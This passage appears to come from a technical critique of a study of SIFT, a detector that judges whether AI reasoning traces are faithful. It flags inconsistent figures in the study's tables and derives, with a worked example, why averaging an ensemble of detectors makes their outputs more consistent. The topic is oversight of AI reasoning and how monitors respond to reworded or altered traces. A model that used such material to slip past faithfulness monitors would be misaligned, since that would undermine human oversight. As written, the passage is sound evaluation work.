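Other inconsistencies affect the ensemble comparison directly. The instance-level detector's AS is 0.29 in the table of ensemble results but 0.76 in the main table. Two other detectors also have lower values in the ensemble table, and all three lower values equal the IVRs in the main table, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. The sensitivities of the corresponding ensembles are 0.03 higher than these lower values, so the source of both the sensitivities and the ensembles' scores is unclear. A later table lists an IVR of 0.055 for a four-seed ensemble, whereas every baseline ensemble in the earlier ensemble table has an IVR of at least 0.214.

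SIFT's sensitivity is uncertain as well. Mohammad and colleagues give 0.76 as the main figure but 0.26 in their discussion of limitations, where they add that two of the three altering changes had only three test pairs each. SIFT also needs hidden states, which the providers of Claude-3 and GPT-4o do not expose. Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge this in one appendix but say in another that they obtained those hidden states through the providers' interfaces.

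The paper's questions and experimental design are useful, but its numbers can't be used to determine whether SIFT beats an ensemble or how much instability comes from seeds. Someone would have to recompute the scores from the traces and verdicts to find out.

### Averaging makes outputs more consistent

There is a mathematical reason to expect ensembles to do well on consistency scores, whatever SIFT's true results are. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measures how much a language model's output changes between two versions of an input, $x$ and $x'$. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zamyatin and colleagues used for disagreement between ensemble members:

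$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, $D$ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For a longer answer, Maloyan fixes one reference text, compares the model's predictions for each next token under $x$ and under $x'$, and averages $D$ over the tokens. The stability score is 1 minus the largest average $D$ that any small change to the input can produce, averaged over inputs.

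Maloyan notes that an argument about averaging probabilities can use the joint convexity of such divergences. If member $i$ of an ensemble predicts $p_i$ for $x$ and $q_i$ for $x'$, joint convexity means that

$$D\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i,\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}q_i\right)\le\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}D(p_i,q_i)$$

So the ensemble's outputs for the two versions of the input never differ more than its members' outputs do on average. $D$ can be read as the amount of information that a single output gives about which version produced it. Averaging is like picking a member at random and hiding which one it was, and hiding the member can't make the version easier to guess. The inequality also holds for Maloyan's stability score as long as all members use the same reference text.

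Suppose two detectors judge a trace and a reworded copy. The table gives the probability that each assigns to "faithful".

| | Original | Reworded | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| Member 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.035 |
| Average of the members' divergences | – | – | 0.091 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.009 |

The ensemble is ten times more consistent than its members are on average, even though neither member is invariant to the rewording. The rewording shifts their outputs in opposite directions, and the shifts mostly cancel. If both members had moved from 0.90 to 0.50, the ensemble would have too, and its divergence would be 0.147, the same as theirs.

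The same example suggests a cleaner way to separate seeds from shift. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in member $i$'s score and $\bar\delta$ the average change. By the same algebra as for the Brier score,

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\delta_i^2=\bar\delta^2+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2$$

The first term on the right is the response that all seeds share, and the second is the part that differs between them. Here the changes are −0.4 and +0.2, so the total is 0.10, of which 0.01 is shared and 0.09 differs between seeds. The two parts add up exactly to the total, with no assumption about overlap. With only a few seeds, the first term contains some seed noise, but a study with more seeds could estimate how much.

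Neither result covers the IVR, which counts reversed verdicts and ignores how much the probability changes. Suppose three members give a trace scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and only the first changes after rewording, to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, no member reverses its verdict, but the ensemble does because its average falls from 0.53 to 0.47. For majority votes, Maloyan proves a guarantee under a stronger condition. If more than half of the members give the same verdict and keep it under every small change, the ensemble keeps it too. Ensembles will often lower the IVR in practice, as they did in Mohammad and colleagues' tables, but the reduction has to be measured.

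The inequality also applies to both harmless and important changes. Averaging can damp the response to a newly added hint just as it damps the response to a reworded sentence, so a better consistency score alone is not evidence of learned invariance. If a detector has learned to ignore wording, its output should change less than that of an equally large ensemble of ordinary detectors when someone rewords a trace, and at least as much when someone makes the trace unfaithful.
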